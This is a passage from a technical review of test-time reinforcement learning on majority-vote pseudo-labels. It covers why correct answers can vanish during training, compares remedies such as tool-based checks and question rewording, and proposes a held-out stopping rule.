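How often a model trained this way beats its own starting vote is less clear. Zuo and colleagues report that on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above its starting vote over 16 samples. The trained model scored 48.9% in their main results, which would put the starting vote below 29%. But Liao and colleagues measured 49.4% for a 16-sample vote on the same test, about level with the trained model. Differences in prompts, temperature or answer extraction may explain the gap between the two vote scores. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, one sample after TTRL beat the 16-sample vote on MATH-500 (73.0% against 65.0%) but lost to it on AIME 2024 (15.8% against 19.2%). Even where training only matches the vote, each later answer needs one call instead of 16.

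TTRL also helped on AIME, where most of the majority labels were wrong at first. Zuo and colleagues attribute the improvement to "lucky hits", in which a wrong label still produces the right reward. Only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's wrong responses were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly received no reward.

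Training can favor wrong answers even when reward accuracy is high. Suppose 8 of 32 responses give the leading wrong answer, 4 give the right answer and 20 give other wrong answers. Those 20 correctly get zero reward, so 62.5% of the rewards are correct. But every positive reward goes to a wrong response, and training makes the 4 right responses less likely.

### How correct answers disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL training. On problems the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer often won votes early on. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on such problems at the start and almost none by the last third of training. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the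 *extinction window*.

Lin and colleagues counted a problem as degraded if the model started at 50% accuracy or better on it and finished more than 20 percentage points lower. Across three models and two tests, 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were newly learned. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because a problem counted as learned only if it rose from below 15% to at least 50%. A problem that rose from 20% to 100% went into a category they describe as having "no significant change".

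The paper's most alarming figure is hard to reconcile with its other results. The paper reports that Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, by an average of 63 points, while its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Even if every group of problems ended with the highest accuracy consistent with its definition and the reported falls, overall accuracy would be only about 45%. The two figures may come from different checkpoints or samples, and they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much damage TTRL does.

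Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show a collapse more directly in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where nearly all its majority answers were wrong. Agreement rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The loss was much greater on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where TTRL lowered the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing among ten options would give.

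Outcomes on those questions depended on the model's starting accuracy. The two models that started above 55% gained 4 and 11 percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 53.6% to 46.0%, and the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct run, which started at 43.5%, collapsed before the end. The same Llama model started at a similar accuracy on MATH-500, 40.3%, but rose to 57.4%. MATH-500 has no list of options, so the model's wrong answers can vary more.

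Wang and colleagues measured accuracy after a fixed amount of training instead of picking the best checkpoint. Stopping earlier might have avoided some of the losses in accuracy, but without labels nobody would have known when to stop.

### Which remedies add new information?

Training treats a wrong majority answer the same as a right one, so correcting it reliably requires information from outside the vote. The table compares the main remedies. Unless the table names a test, the results are average accuracies over four tests, with ordinary TTRL and with the remedy.

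| Remedy | Outside information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool checks (Liao and colleagues) | Output of a program or logic solver | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024: 15.8% → 20.8% |
| Confidence weights (tested by Lin and colleagues) | None | Llama-3.2-3B: 24.1% → 29.6%; Qwen2.5-7B: 42.3% → 42.0% |
| Varied questions (Bai and colleagues) | None | Qwen2.5-7B: 46.0% → 48.7%; Qwen3-4B: 54.0% → 61.5% |
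| More samples (Wang and colleagues) | None | Steadier labels and training |

To check responses with a tool, Liao and colleagues have a language model turn each response's calculation into a short Python program and run it. If the output matches the response's answer, that response gets five votes instead of one. If ten responses give the same wrong answer and fail the check, while three give the right answer and pass, the right answer wins by 15 votes to 10.

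The check improved on TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test, although some of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The checking model doesn't have to be stronger than the one in training. When Llama-3.2-3B checked its own responses, its AIME accuracy rose from 13.3% to 16.9%, almost as much as with a separate checker. But one checker was right about only 73% of responses, and giving extra votes to responses that passed worked better than discarding all those that failed.

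On puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. A solver can almost completely solve such puzzles, so its checks come close to an answer key, which few practical tasks have.

Confidence weights come from the same model as the answers, so a model that is confidently wrong can still train on its mistake. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes *RESTRAIN* as using soft weights for the pseudo-labels and penalising low-confidence responses. Its own method accepts a majority answer as a positive label only when the consensus is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority labels for discarding the other information that samples provide about the distribution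 of answers. Keeping more of the distribution can preserve a correct minority answer, but it can't identify which minority answer is correct.

Rewording the questions can correct a majority answer that depends on the wording. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model rewrite each question during training, skipping questions with agreement below 12.5% or above 87.5%. One kind of update uses a separate vote for each wording. The other pools samples from all the wordings and rewards every response that matches the joint majority. If the right answer gets 4 votes out of 10 on the original wording and 7 out of 10 on each of two rewordings, it wins the pooled vote with 18 of 30. The model sees its own majority answer when it rewrites the question, so a wrong answer could also slant the new wordings towards the mistake.

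Taking more samples per question makes the labels more consistent. When Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 samples per question on AMC, the labels varied less and training was more stable with more samples. But more samples improve a label only if the correct answer is already the model's most likely one, and otherwise they make a wrong label more certain.

Other methods limit the damage without trying to find the right answer. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best of three others in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but in two of those 24 every method collapsed. Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while the majority answer keeps changing and give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. They also often skip questions whose answer was once contested but has since settled. Qwen2.5-7B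 averaged 45.5% accuracy with their method, compared with 42.3% with TTRL. They report that it works best on problems that the model initially gets right 30 to 70% of the time.

### Model family and contamination

Zuo and colleagues found the largest gains in Qwen base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 40 points on MATH-500. Its instruction-tuned version started at 73.2% in Wang and colleagues' tests and gained less than five points. TTRL thus brought the base model to about the accuracy that ordinary instruction tuning had already produced.

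Part of the base model's gain probably came from learning to answer briefly and in a readable form. A response that runs past the limit of 3,072 tokens can't earn a point, however good its reasoning. Before training, the model scored lower on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels (25.9%) than on the middle one (36.3%), which is hard to explain by mathematical ability alone. When Zuo and colleagues trained it on only the easiest problems, its average response fell from 2,339 tokens to 624 and its accuracy rose to 71.2%.

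Models from other families also improved, usually by less. On MATH-500, TTRL added 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 10 for Mistral-Nemo and 5 for Ministral-8B. The models also differed in starting point and instruction tuning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the model family.

Contamination is another concern, because a model that saw a test's answers during pretraining may need little further training to recall them. Wang and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues (2025) that found improvements even with spurious rewards, and work by Wu and colleagues (2025) on memorisation. The best evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation comes from AIME 2025, which was held in February 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models were released. In Wang and colleagues' tests, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 6.1% to 17.4% on that exam and from 12.2% to 20.0% on AIME 2024. Each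 exam has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to two or three problems.

To measure how much the vote itself contributes, researchers can train a second copy of the model on the same questions but reward any response that finishes within the token limit and gives a readable answer. If this control improves as much as the copy trained on majority answers, that copy has mainly learned the format. Testing both copies on questions written after the model's release reduces the risk that the questions were in its original training data.

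### What to monitor and when to stop

Agreement and the *flip rate*, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one round to the next, can be measured without labels. In Lin and colleagues' runs, the flip rate typically rose and then fell before accuracy dropped. But it also falls in successful training, as answers settle on the right one, and agreement rises whether training succeeds or fails. On multiple-choice questions, counting how often each letter is the majority answer also helps, since a collapsed model may choose the same letter for nearly every question.

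Only labelled questions can separate success from collapse. A workable rule needs two sets of about 200 each:

1. Pick the first set at random from the training questions and hide its labels from the training procedure. These questions then undergo the same reinforcement as the rest. Keep the second set out of training altogether.
2. Before training, compare single samples with a vote on the first set. If the vote isn't clearly more accurate, don't train.
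3. At regular intervals, draw several samples per question from the first set. For each question, compute the change in the share of correct samples since the best checkpoint so far.
4. Stop if the average change is more than two standard errors below zero, or if five checks in a row bring no improvement.
5. Return to the best checkpoint and measure it on the second set, because choosing the highest of many scores makes the first set's result look too good.

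If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error with 200 questions is 0.4/√200, or 2.8 points, and the rule reacts to a fall of about six points. With 50 questions, it reacts to a fall of about eleven. Either sample is large enough to detect a collapse like the one on MMLU-Pro, but not a slow loss of two or three points. Checking repeatedly will sometimes stop a run because of a single bad round. Stopping unnecessarily is less serious than continuing too long, since you can resume from a saved checkpoint, whereas further training may not recover a correct answer that the model has stopped producing.
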